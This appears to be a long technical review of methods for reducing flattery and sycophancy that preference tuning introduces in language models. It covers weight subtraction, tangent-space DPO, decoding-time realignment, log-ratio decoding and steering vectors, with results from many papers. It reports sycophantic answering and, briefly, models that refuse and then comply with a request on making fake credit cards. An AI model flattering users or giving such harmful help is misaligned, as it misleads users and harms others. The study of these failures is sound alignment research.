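*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* shows that subtraction can work, but not when it will leave other preferences alone. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls the necessary condition weight disentanglement. Each weight vector must affect the model's outputs only on its own inputs. For a flattery direction $w$, this means

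$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{tuned}} - k w) = f(x;\, \theta_{\text{tuned}})$$

for every input $x$ that has nothing to do with flattery. The paper found that an image model called CLIP came close to meeting this condition, but only in a small region around its original weights. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), this explains why task arithmetic works better when fine-tuning uses few steps and a small learning rate.

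For small edits, the output changes by about $-k\,w \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x)$, so the condition becomes $w \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x) = 0$. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that this holds if the two tasks depend on separate internal features, as recognising cars and digits might. If the tasks share features, as flattery and appropriate encouragement very likely do, the guarantee no longer applies.

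The original definition also assumes that each task has its own inputs, but a chat assistant can be both helpful and flattering in reply to the same prompt. Sasaki and Sato (2026) avoid this problem in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* by treating a whole preference pair as the input and its margin as the output. A flattery correction is then well targeted if it changes the margins of pairs that differ in flattery and no others.

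### Training preferences in the tangent space

Subtraction is more predictable when the logits respond linearly to changes in the weights. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, makes this exact by dropping the higher-order terms from the expansion that explained weight mixing:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\delta) = f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\delta$$

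The starting weights $\theta_0$ stay frozen, and DPO trains only the update δ. Separately trained updates then have exactly additive effects on the logits.

Erdogan used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 6,000 pairs for each of two preferences, helpfulness and brevity. The table shows the results of combining the full helpfulness update with different amounts of the brevity update. Each cell gives the share of held-out helpfulness pairs, then of brevity pairs, in which the model gave the preferred reply the higher average log-probability.

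| Brevity coefficient | Ordinary DPO | Tangent-space DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% / 27.9% | 78.5% / 30.5% |
| 0.2 | 66.6% / 33.1% | 79.0% / 31.3% |
| 0.3 | 44.6% / 40.5% | 79.1% / 31.9% |
| 1 | 42.3% / 46.1% | 79.2% / 36.5% |
| 5 | 44.9% / 43.7% | 73.9% / 41.9% |

With ordinary DPO, less than a third of the brevity update was enough to push helpfulness accuracy below chance, even though the brevity and helpfulness updates were nearly orthogonal in most layers. Random vectors with a billion entries are nearly orthogonal too, so a cosine similarity near zero is poor evidence that two preferences can change independently. Whether they can depends on the product of $w$ with the gradients.

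The comparison favours tangent-space DPO somewhat, because the ordinary helpfulness update used five times its learning rate and the ordinary brevity update twice. Some of the breakdown may come from that. Reducing the ordinary helpfulness coefficient from 1 to 0.8 also restored accuracy to 79.2% at a brevity coefficient of 0.2. Neither method taught brevity well, since even the models trained only for brevity ranked about 39% of those pairs correctly. (Erdogan also reports scores from a reward model, but these are less reliable. They give the same ordinary DPO mixture 31.5 for helpfulness in one sweep and 50.5 in another.)

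Linearity makes side effects more predictable but doesn't eliminate them, as the last row shows. Linearised training took about 3.5 hours for each preference instead of 2.5, and the finished model has to compute the extra derivative term whenever it runs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* also found that linearised models were less accurate on individual tasks. The method can't separate preferences that an ordinary DPO run has already mixed. At best, a developer could linearise around the tuned model and learn a new flattery direction there.

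### Sparse gradients in ordinary DPO

Sasaki and Sato are more optimistic about ordinary DPO. Their analysis starts from the gradient of each pair's margin at the reference weights:

$$\Phi_i = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

They assume that margins change linearly with the weights, that a single update could rank every training pair correctly, and that each $\Phi_i$ has at most $s$ nonzero entries. The last assumption is plausible because the two replies in a pair often share words, especially near the start, and the gradients for those words cancel.

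Sasaki and Sato prove that the direction of DPO's total update converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin, because DPO gives more weight to badly ranked pairs. That direction is a weighted sum of $\Phi_i$ over the hardest pairs, called support pairs. With $m$ support pairs, it has at most $m \times s$ nonzero entries. This could explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO leaves most individual weights unchanged.

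The measurements support parts of the argument. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% under supervised fine-tuning. In a three-epoch run on 1,000 pairs, a tenth of the pairs accounted for 52% of the accumulated training weight in Llama-3-8B and 44% in Mistral-7B.

But the bound on the whole update is loose. A GPT-2 Medium experiment with 100 pairs had at most 11 support pairs. If each gradient has about 5% of its entries away from zero, the bound allows 57% of all weights to change. For GPT-2 Small, the same calculation gives more than 100%. Real preference datasets have many thousands of pairs, which makes it even harder for this theorem to guarantee a sparse update.

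Sasaki and Sato then tested whether preferences interfere with each other by multiplying the update for one dataset by the average gradient for another. In GPT-2, the result was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. Some of that difference may come from scale, because the DPO gradient includes a factor β, often 0.1, that the supervised gradient lacks. Averaging can also hide interference that helps some pairs and harms others.

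Comparing which weights matter most avoids the problem of scale. For helpfulness and harmlessness in GPT-2 Medium, the sets of weights with the largest 1% of gradients overlapped by 11% under DPO and 49% under supervised fine-tuning, measured as the number of shared weights divided by all the weights in either set. DPO separates the two preferences better, but their overlap is still far above the 0.5% or so expected by chance. Adding the two DPO updates together lowered each preference score by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the supervised updates.

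These results suggest a variation on contrastive weight steering. A single short DPO run on matched pairs, with a candid reply chosen over a flattering one, would contrast the two behaviours at every training step. It might need one fine-tuned copy of the model instead of two and produce a direction that interferes less with other preferences. The sparsity would be weaker if the two replies shared few words.

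### What happens when directions overlap

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights specific to safety. They took the strongest directions of the weight change that safety or alignment training made in Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful replies and removed those directions from the update. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the chosen directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The pattern was the same in a Llama model they had safety-tuned with DPO.

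This is strong evidence against cutting out the largest directions of Δ. It is weaker evidence against using a direction built from contrasting examples, because the largest changes can mostly reflect the training texts, as Altaf found. Ponkshe and colleagues' results also contain hints of partial separation. When they kept only the strongest half of the alignment directions in Llama-2-7B, 52% of the harmfulness added by harmful fine-tuning remained, compared with 21% for a random half. About 60% of the maths gain from useful fine-tuning remained with the strongest half, and about 50% with a random half.

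Overlap can make plain subtraction ineffective as well as harmful, because the developer has to stop before the model loses too much ability. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) had this problem with Llama-2-7B in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. They reduced the overlap by comparing the toxic task vector with vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, whose training data ranged from physics books to instructions. In each weight matrix, they identified the output directions that the vectors shared, removed those directions from the toxic vector and subtracted the rest from the model's weights.

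| Edit | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the plain toxic vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtract it without the shared part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Subtracting the plain vector barely improved one toxicity score and lowered ability by 4.4 points. Removing the shared part improved both toxicity scores and recovered most of the lost ability. Using only two vectors to find the shared part caused the largest loss of ability.

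The technique works only with low-rank weight differences. A full-rank square matrix reaches every output direction, so if all the matrices were full-rank, every direction would count as shared and none would be left to subtract. DPO's weight differences are close to full rank, so a developer would first have to train low-rank adapters for the behaviour or discard the weaker directions.

Developers can check the effect of subtracting a vector by also adding it at the same strength. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a robot. Subtracting the vector for one skill cut success at that skill to 0% and left a control task at 100%. Adding it left the skill at 50% and the control task at 90%, so the sign of the edit mattered and not just its size. Combining vectors was riskier. Adding the average of several skill vectors preserved success rates of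 90% and 100%, but adding their sum, an edit about twice as large, reduced them to 0% and 5%. A developer who subtracts directions for padding, flattery and harmful compliance together therefore needs to test the combined edit, even if each one works alone.

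## Decoding with the implicit reward

A weight edit affects every prompt until someone undoes it. A developer who has both checkpoints can instead keep the weights unchanged, run the two models side by side and combine their predictions for each token. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment (DeRa). The mixing coefficient λ has the same meaning as before, but the developer can change it for a single user, question or conversation turn.

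### One tuned model stands in for many

The derivation starts from the exact solution to the preference-tuning objective, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Tuning with the coefficient $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$ would give

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big)^{\lambda}$$

The model tuned at $\beta$ already reveals the reward, since $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $Z(x)\,\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this gives

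$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

The factor $Z(x)^\lambda$ is the same for every reply, so the constant $C(x)$ absorbs it. Models tuned at different KL strengths are therefore all geometric mixtures of the reference and any one tuned model. Mixing the weights led to a similar formula only when Δ was small, but this result holds for a Δ of any size, provided tuning reached the optimum.

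Computing $C(x)$ would mean summing over every possible reply, so DeRa applies the formula to one token at a time. Multiplying powers of the two models' next-token probabilities amounts to adding multiples of their logits, which gives

$$\hat\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_t^{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_t^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

where $h_t$ is a model's list of logits at step $t$ and softmax means exponentiating and rescaling. Generation then repeats four steps:

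1. Give both models the prompt and the reply so far, and read their next-token logits.
2. Combine the two lists of logits using λ.
3. Apply softmax and sample a token.
4. Append that token to the text that both models see, and stop if it ends the reply.

### What the token-by-token version misses

The exact mixture rescales once, over whole replies, whereas DeRa rescales at every step by

$$Z_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

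This sum is 1 wherever the two models agree. Where they disagree, it is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1, and above 1 for larger λ, with no upper limit. DeRa divides each reply's probability by the product of these sums. Because the product differs between replies, dividing by it distorts their relative probabilities.

Suppose a reply can open with "Your" or "The", and both models give each word a probability of 50%. After "Your", the models' probabilities are identical. After "The", there are two possible endings, to which the reference gives 90% and 10% and the tuned model 10% and 90%. At λ = 2, the exact mixture opens with "The" 89% of the time, because the ending that tuning favoured comes after it. DeRa opens with "The" 50% of the time, because the models give the same probabilities for the first word and DeRa doesn't account for later ones. At λ = 0.5 the gap is smaller, with the exact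 mixture opening with "The" 37.5% of the time and DeRa still 50%.

Interpolation should therefore imitate retraining better than extrapolation does. Neither will be perfect, because a real DPO run doesn't reach the theoretical optimum either.

### The three replies under different values of λ

If each reply in the earlier example were a single token, DeRa would be exact and would give these probabilities:

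| λ | Helpful | Curt | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

As with mixed weights, helpfulness and flattery rise and fall together. DeRa needs λ = 0.2 to match the ideally selective correction's 0.235 for flattery. That setting discards 80% of the wanted margin and makes the curt reply the most common one again.

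### How closely DeRa matches retraining

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa on a deliberately crude reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a small summarisation model, T5-small, to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with no reward for content. A model can satisfy this reward by copying its input and cutting it off at the right point. Across the values of λ they tried, DeRa's summaries earned about the same reward as those from models retrained at the matching KL strength, and had similar lengths. A judge model also rated the summaries lower as the length reward rose.

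They then trained a larger T5 model on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, tried λ from 0.5 to 10, and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the results on 1,000 posts. Summaries generated with λ above 1 beat the tuned model's, and retraining at those strengths confirmed the improvement. When they tuned with DPO instead, the DeRa results suggested a λ below 1. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates even above λ = 1. A second measure was how often a model gives the chosen summary a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ grew, which fits the argument about looking ahead.

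*DeRaDiff* by Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. For λ between 0 and 1, the realigned and retrained models differed by 0.00036 on average in PickScore, an automated image rating whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.0014. Above 1, image quality eventually deteriorated. The researchers warn that extrapolation can produce an invalid variance, but their main theorem gives both models the same variance, which the mixture then keeps for any λ. In that case, the damage must come from extrapolating the means.

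Text also breaks down at high λ. Liu and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any. Near λ = 0 it added arguments, and at λ = 2 it rewrote the list faithfully. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray numbers. They also asked Zephyr-7B, the DPO-tuned chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1/6 it answered by condemning the crime and then offering an overview of how to commit it. It refused at λ = 1 and ran words together at λ = 10. These are single examples, but the Zephyr one shows how lowering λ to reduce flattery could weaken refusals.

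Zephyr also gives some evidence that tuning's effects fade at different rates. Results from DeRa suggested that λ = 0.5 would reduce conversation quality only slightly, so Liu and colleagues retrained the model at twice the original β to check. The retrained model averaged 7.23 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. It kept 80% of DPO's gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and recovered 73% of the loss on GSM8K. Some of that recovery may again be due to answer format, since this model's score also rose under extrapolation.

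Extrapolation seems to work better in larger models. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, ran DeRa at λ = 2 on four DPO models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests with an automated judge, the win rate rose from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. Llama-3.2-3B improved on Arena-Hard but got worse at both turns of MT-Bench. (Zhu and colleagues list identical AlpacaEval scores for the two small models, probably a copying error, so those scores can't settle the matter.)

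### The cost of running two models

In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) timed another method that, like DeRa, runs both models for every token. On a single GPU, it generated text at about half the normal speed (59% for OLMo 2 7B). Two GPUs in parallel raised this to about 75%.

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* saves memory by keeping both behaviours in one network. During generation, the model processes the text once with its added preference layer and once without it, then mixes the two sets of logits. The two passes share all the other weights, although each needs its own cache of intermediate results. The table shows how changing λ affected Qwen2.5-7B.

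| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at first turns would choose λ = 2, the worst setting for second turns and for maths. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 kept 95% of the first-turn gain, undid about half of the maths loss and gave better second-turn results than either end of the range. Llama-3.1-8B, however, scored higher on GSM8K at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.

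The researchers blame the second-turn decline on the preference data, UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations. An extra epoch of supervised fine-tuning on longer conversations greatly reduced the decline. Lowering λ from 2 in the first turn to 0.3 in the second raised the second-turn score from 5.58 to 7.71, which no fixed edit to the weights could have done. A developer could also lower λ only after the first turn to target flattery that appears mainly when a user pushes back.

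Another way to avoid the extra computation is to train one model to imitate the mixture. Zhu and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version that reinforcement learning had made more accurate and more concise. They trained the original model for 200 steps of 16 examples to match the mixed predictions. At λ = 1.5, the resulting model used 37% fewer tokens than the original, compared with 34% for the version trained by reinforcement learning, and it was at least as accurate on all three maths benchmarks. At λ = 10, it used 51% fewer tokens but lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added, performing about as well as the original model.

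Extrapolation reduced padding here only because tuning had already trained the model to be brief. Repeating the procedure can also harm accuracy. In a second round, the model scored 14.6% on one maths competition, about half the original model's 30.0%.

### Lowering flattery alone

Selective correction needs a log-ratio that is large for flattering replies and near zero for everything else. Liu and colleagues extend their formula to several tuned models, each with its own coefficient, and nothing in the algebra prevents a coefficient from being negative. Suppose a developer tunes a copy of the reference towards flattery and calls it $\pi_F$. Giving the ordinary tuned model a coefficient of 1 and the flattering copy a coefficient of $-k$ produces

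$$\hat\pi \propto \pi_{\text{tuned}}\left(\frac{\pi_F}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-k}$$

or, in logits, $h^{\text{tuned}} - k\,(h^F - h^{\text{ref}})$.

In the three-reply example, suppose this log-ratio is 1 for the flattering reply and 0 for the other two. With k = 0.56, the probabilities of the helpful, curt and flattering replies become 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24, matching the ideally selective correction. With k = 1, they become 0.64, 0.19 and 0.17, so flattery is rarer than in the reference model. The odds of helpful against curt stay at 3.3 in both cases. A real log-ratio will also affect other preferences, just as a flattery direction in the weights does. This version also runs three models for every token.

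A prompt can replace the extra models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, run one model on the same question with and without a stated preference, such as a dislike of games. They score a reply by

$$S(y) = \sum_t \gamma^t\big[(1-\lambda)\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \log \pi(y_t \mid x, p, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $p$ is the stated preference and γ is a discount factor that can give later tokens less weight. If γ is 1, the score is the reply's ordinary log-probability plus λ times the amount by which stating the preference raises it. Their justification treats the model's reward as one part for answering the question and another for respecting the preference, with λ rescaling only the second part.

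The score ranks finished replies or branches of a search and does not choose individual tokens. The model has already written every candidate in the ordinary way, which probably explains why λ = 20 is usable here, even though DeRa would produce nonsense at that value. Relying on ranking also limits the correction, since it can't help if every candidate is flattering.

On PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects a preference the user stated earlier, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0 with ordinary decoding. Choosing the best of 16 replies by REAR score raised this to 74.1, and a tree search raised it to 77.7. Asking the model to judge its own replies raised it only to 69.0. REAR also outperformed a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks when both chose among complete replies. In tests on maths problems, the gains disappeared when the stated preference was irrelevant, so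 they seem to depend on what the preference says.

The effect weakened in longer conversations. When five unrelated turns separated the preference from the question, the tree search scored 33.4, and after 100 turns it scored 7.2. Ordinary decoding did worse, at 13.3 and 4.0. A developer using an instruction such as "give candid feedback without praise" could repeat it before each reply, which might avoid this decline. The experiments don't cover flattery. A log-ratio based on such an instruction would also capture what the model associates with the instruction, which may differ from what it learned in preference tuning.

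### Borrowing a small model's log-ratio

The log-ratio and the model it corrects don't have to be the same size. In emulated fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues discuss alongside a close relative called proxy tuning, a small pair of models supplies the change and a large model supplies the rest:

$$\log \hat\pi = \log \pi_{\text{large}} + \log \pi_{\text{small, tuned}} - \log \pi_{\text{small, ref}} + \text{constant}$$

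A developer could train a small model to flatter less and apply its log-ratio to a large model with the same vocabulary. If computing time is proportional to the number of parameters, guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter ones adds 20%, compared with 100% for DeRa at full size. Liu and colleagues describe proxy tuning as competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on various benchmarks.

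Weak-to-strong search instead uses the small pair's log-ratio to choose among several candidate passages written by the large model, as Berdoz and colleagues explain. Because the small models only rank these passages, they can't introduce wording that the large model would never produce.

The two models in a log-ratio need to match. Berdoz and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter DPO model with its own SFT checkpoint, then with unrelated instruction-tuned Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Guiding decoding with the SFT checkpoint raised an automated reward score on the Skywork preference dataset from 13.6 to 19.3. Subtracting the smaller models' logits instead gave scores of 13.1 and 10.9, below the 13.6 baseline. On two other datasets, the mismatched models gave at most a fraction of the SFT checkpoint's benefit. A log-ratio between unrelated models includes every difference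 between them, from training data to size, and preference tuning may account for little of it.

Differences in vocabulary are another obstacle, which *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) addresses by mixing logits across tokenisers. It mixes in the predictions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, for the first few tokens of a reply, then lets the larger model continue alone. The mixing lasts six tokens for most models, but DeepSeek-Math-7B needed 20 because after six it would begin with a refusal and then comply anyway. Correcting only the opening may therefore not be enough to correct the whole reply.

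### Treating the log-ratio as a measure of quality

DeRa at λ below 1 uses the log-ratio only to undo part of what tuning did. Berdoz and colleagues' alignment-aware decoding, or AAD, relies on it much more heavily. At each step it keeps the tokens that the tuned model considers reasonably likely, then picks the one whose probability tuning raised by the largest factor:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in V_\alpha}\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

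The set $V_\alpha$ contains every token with at least α times the probability of the most likely token. Berdoz and colleagues use α = 0.1. Without this filter, the rule would often choose an implausible token whose probability had risen from nearly zero to slightly more. AAD is equivalent to DeRa with an infinite λ, restricted to tokens in $V_\alpha$.

The argument for it is that even a perfectly tuned policy inherits the reference model's habits. For two replies,

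$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

so the policy can favour a reply with a lower reward if the reference liked it enough. Dividing out the reference removes that inheritance. In the three-reply example, however, the inheritance protects the user. The tuned model gives the helpful reply more often than the flattering one, although the flattering reply has a slightly higher implicit reward. If each reply were a single token, all three would pass AAD's filter and AAD would choose the flattering one every time.

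The reported results are still good. GPT-4 preferred AAD to the tuned model's ordinary output in 71.5% of comparisons for OLMo 2 7B and 75.2% for the 13B version. Human raters favored AAD by a smaller margin. In a study with 40 raters, AAD beat ordinary decoding in 58.7% of comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork, while a reward model had preferred AAD in 72% of comparisons for a model of the same kind. The raters made 502 judgments across four baselines. If these were divided evenly, the 95% interval for the 58.7% runs from about 50% to 67%, so the raters' preference is only just distinguishable from chance.

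AAD also helped less after full fine-tuning than after training with low-rank adapters, and it gave mixed results on models tuned by reinforcement learning. On one dataset, a milder use of the log-ratio beat AAD on both fully fine-tuned models.

Using the log-ratio more aggressively made results worse. When Berdoz and colleagues searched several continuations at once for the highest total log-ratio, scores fell rapidly as the search widened. They had to ignore the log-ratio wherever the model already gave one next token a high probability. They also trained the model on new preference pairs, with AAD's replies as the chosen responses. On two additional datasets, one round of this training usually helped, but after a second the model lost to the original more often than it won. These failures suggest that the log-ratio tracks quality better near the replies the model would normally write than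 elsewhere.

### Does the implicit reward rank unfamiliar replies correctly?

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference datasets, starting from three language models, and measured how often each ranked the chosen reply higher. On held-out data from the training source, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

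Those few points mattered in further training. Lin, Seto and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write new replies, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit ones.

Razin and colleagues traced the weakness of implicit reward models to the specific words in the training replies. They refuted another proposed explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must be able to write good replies as well as recognise them. In a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once, their implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but couldn't write a single valid route.

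In the clearest experiment, the chosen replies agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrased replies, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy and the implicit ones fell to about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

Their analysis of a single training step shows how this can happen. Raising the reward of a chosen reply also raises the reward of other replies that use the same tokens in similar contexts. But the probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position sum to one, so the same step can lower the reward of a synonym that would have fit there. An explicit reward model instead scores the hidden state at the end of a reply, which is often similar for two replies with the same meaning.

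In larger tests on ordinary chat preferences, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated replies, but matched or beat them when the subject changed from chat to maths or code. Lin, Seto and colleagues had found that the implicit reward also did worse after a change of subject, when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The two results involve different tasks and models, so a change of subject may hurt the implicit reward only in some cases.

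Sensitivity to wording is the bigger worry for a correction. A log-ratio trained to penalise "brilliant" might not penalise "masterly", and could make it more likely. Before relying on one, a developer should have another model reword the flattering test replies and check that the log-ratio still ranks them below candid ones.

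## Steering activations against a learned preference

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states, or removes one, while the model generates text. Because it acts on hidden states, it may depend less on exact wording than a correction based on a log-ratio does. It leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't require a second model during generation, and the developer can change its strength for each reply.

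### Building the vector and taking it out

To correct flattery, a developer follows four steps:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same prompts, one flattering and one candid.
2. Run the model on each reply and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over the reply.
3. Average the flattering states, average the candid ones, and subtract to get the steering vector $v$.
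4. During generation, change the hidden state at that layer for every token.

The last step usually takes one of two forms, adding the vector with a negative coefficient or projecting it out:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \;\; (\alpha < 0), \qquad\qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two flattering replies have the states (3, 6) and (5, 4), and the candid replies paired with them have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference $v$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. The score of a state $h$ along $v$ is $h \cdot v / 5$.

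| State | Score | After adding −v | After projecting v out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply (3, 6) | 6.6 | (0, 2), score 1.6 | (−0.96, 0.72), score 0 |
| Candid reply (0, 2) | 1.6 | (−3, −2), score −3.4 | (−0.96, 0.72), score 0 |
| Maths answer (4, −3) | 0 | (1, −7), score −5 | (4, −3), score 0 |

Subtraction turns the flattering state into its candid counterpart, but it also shifts the candid reply and the maths answer by the same amount. Projection leaves the maths answer unchanged, but it sets every score to 0, which slightly overshoots the average of 1.4 for candid replies.

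Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the average difference is the constant shift that minimises the mean squared distance between the shifted states and their partners. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The average difference produced the intended answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for a vector taken from a classifier and 53% for the main direction of variation among the differences. Some of that gap may come from the vectors' sizes, because the main-direction vector had length 1 and the largest multiplier tested was 3.

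The developer still has to choose a layer and a strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ranks layers by how well the two groups separate along the vector, measured as the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread within them. Trying only the three best-ranked layers took 15 test runs instead of 110. It typically kept 97% of the best available gain on multiple-choice questions, and it kept 90% to 100% on open-ended replies.

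Adding the vector raised the share of sycophantic answers from 54% to 78% in Gemma-2-9B and from 62% to 74% in Qwen3.5-9B, but lowered it from 86% to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. All these runs were meant to increase sycophancy, so they show whether the vector influences the model but not how well subtracting it would work.

### Persona vectors and sycophancy

Writing contrasting replies by hand is slow. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method called persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It generates contrasting replies from a description of a trait, filters them, and uses the average difference in the model's activations as a vector for that trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests subtracting such vectors to suppress traits that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

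The model writes both sets of replies, under different system prompts. For sycophancy, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used one prompt that encouraged the trait and another that only asked the model to be helpful. Hundia and colleagues used a second prompt that asked for the opposite of the trait instead. The prompt that only asks for helpfulness seems safer for a correction, since subtracting a contrast between opposites may make the model harsh, as may also happen with weight edits.

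Some traits respond to steering much more than others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and added them at increasing strength, while a language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. Sycophancy, exaggeration and hallucination rose the most. Of 19 general traits, 16 responded in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. Nine traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, barely moved in either model.

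Zeng and colleagues infer that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and hardly affects the defaults. If so, it would be a poor tool for correcting a habit that preference tuning has made a default. But they counted a trait as a default only if it scored at least 70 before steering and gained no more than 10 points, and a trait that starts at 90 cannot gain more than that. They only added vectors, so subtracting one might still weaken a strong habit. As with weight edits, combining vectors is risky, because adding two at once sometimes weakened both traits.

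Kelkar and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 multiple-choice pairs, which they compared with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. Their test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user first states an opinion. Before steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 59.7% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B did so 84%. The targeted vector lowered Gemma's rate by 8.9 percentage points, and the Skeptic vector lowered it by 9.6.

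On a finer measure, the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, the three role vectors averaged 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Yet they were nearly orthogonal to the targeted vector, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sycophancy lies along one direction. Either several directions reduce sycophancy, or almost any large change to the activations does.

The second explanation seems to account for part of the Qwen result. Random vectors of the same size also lowered Qwen's sycophancy, and the targeted vector's effect exceeded their average by less than two standard deviations. In Gemma, random vectors did very little. A sycophancy rate near 50% would not by itself prove that a correction had worked. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a broken model that always chose option A would also score 50%. Qwen still answered correctly on all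 16 factual claims under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, but Kelkar and colleagues did not test general ability.

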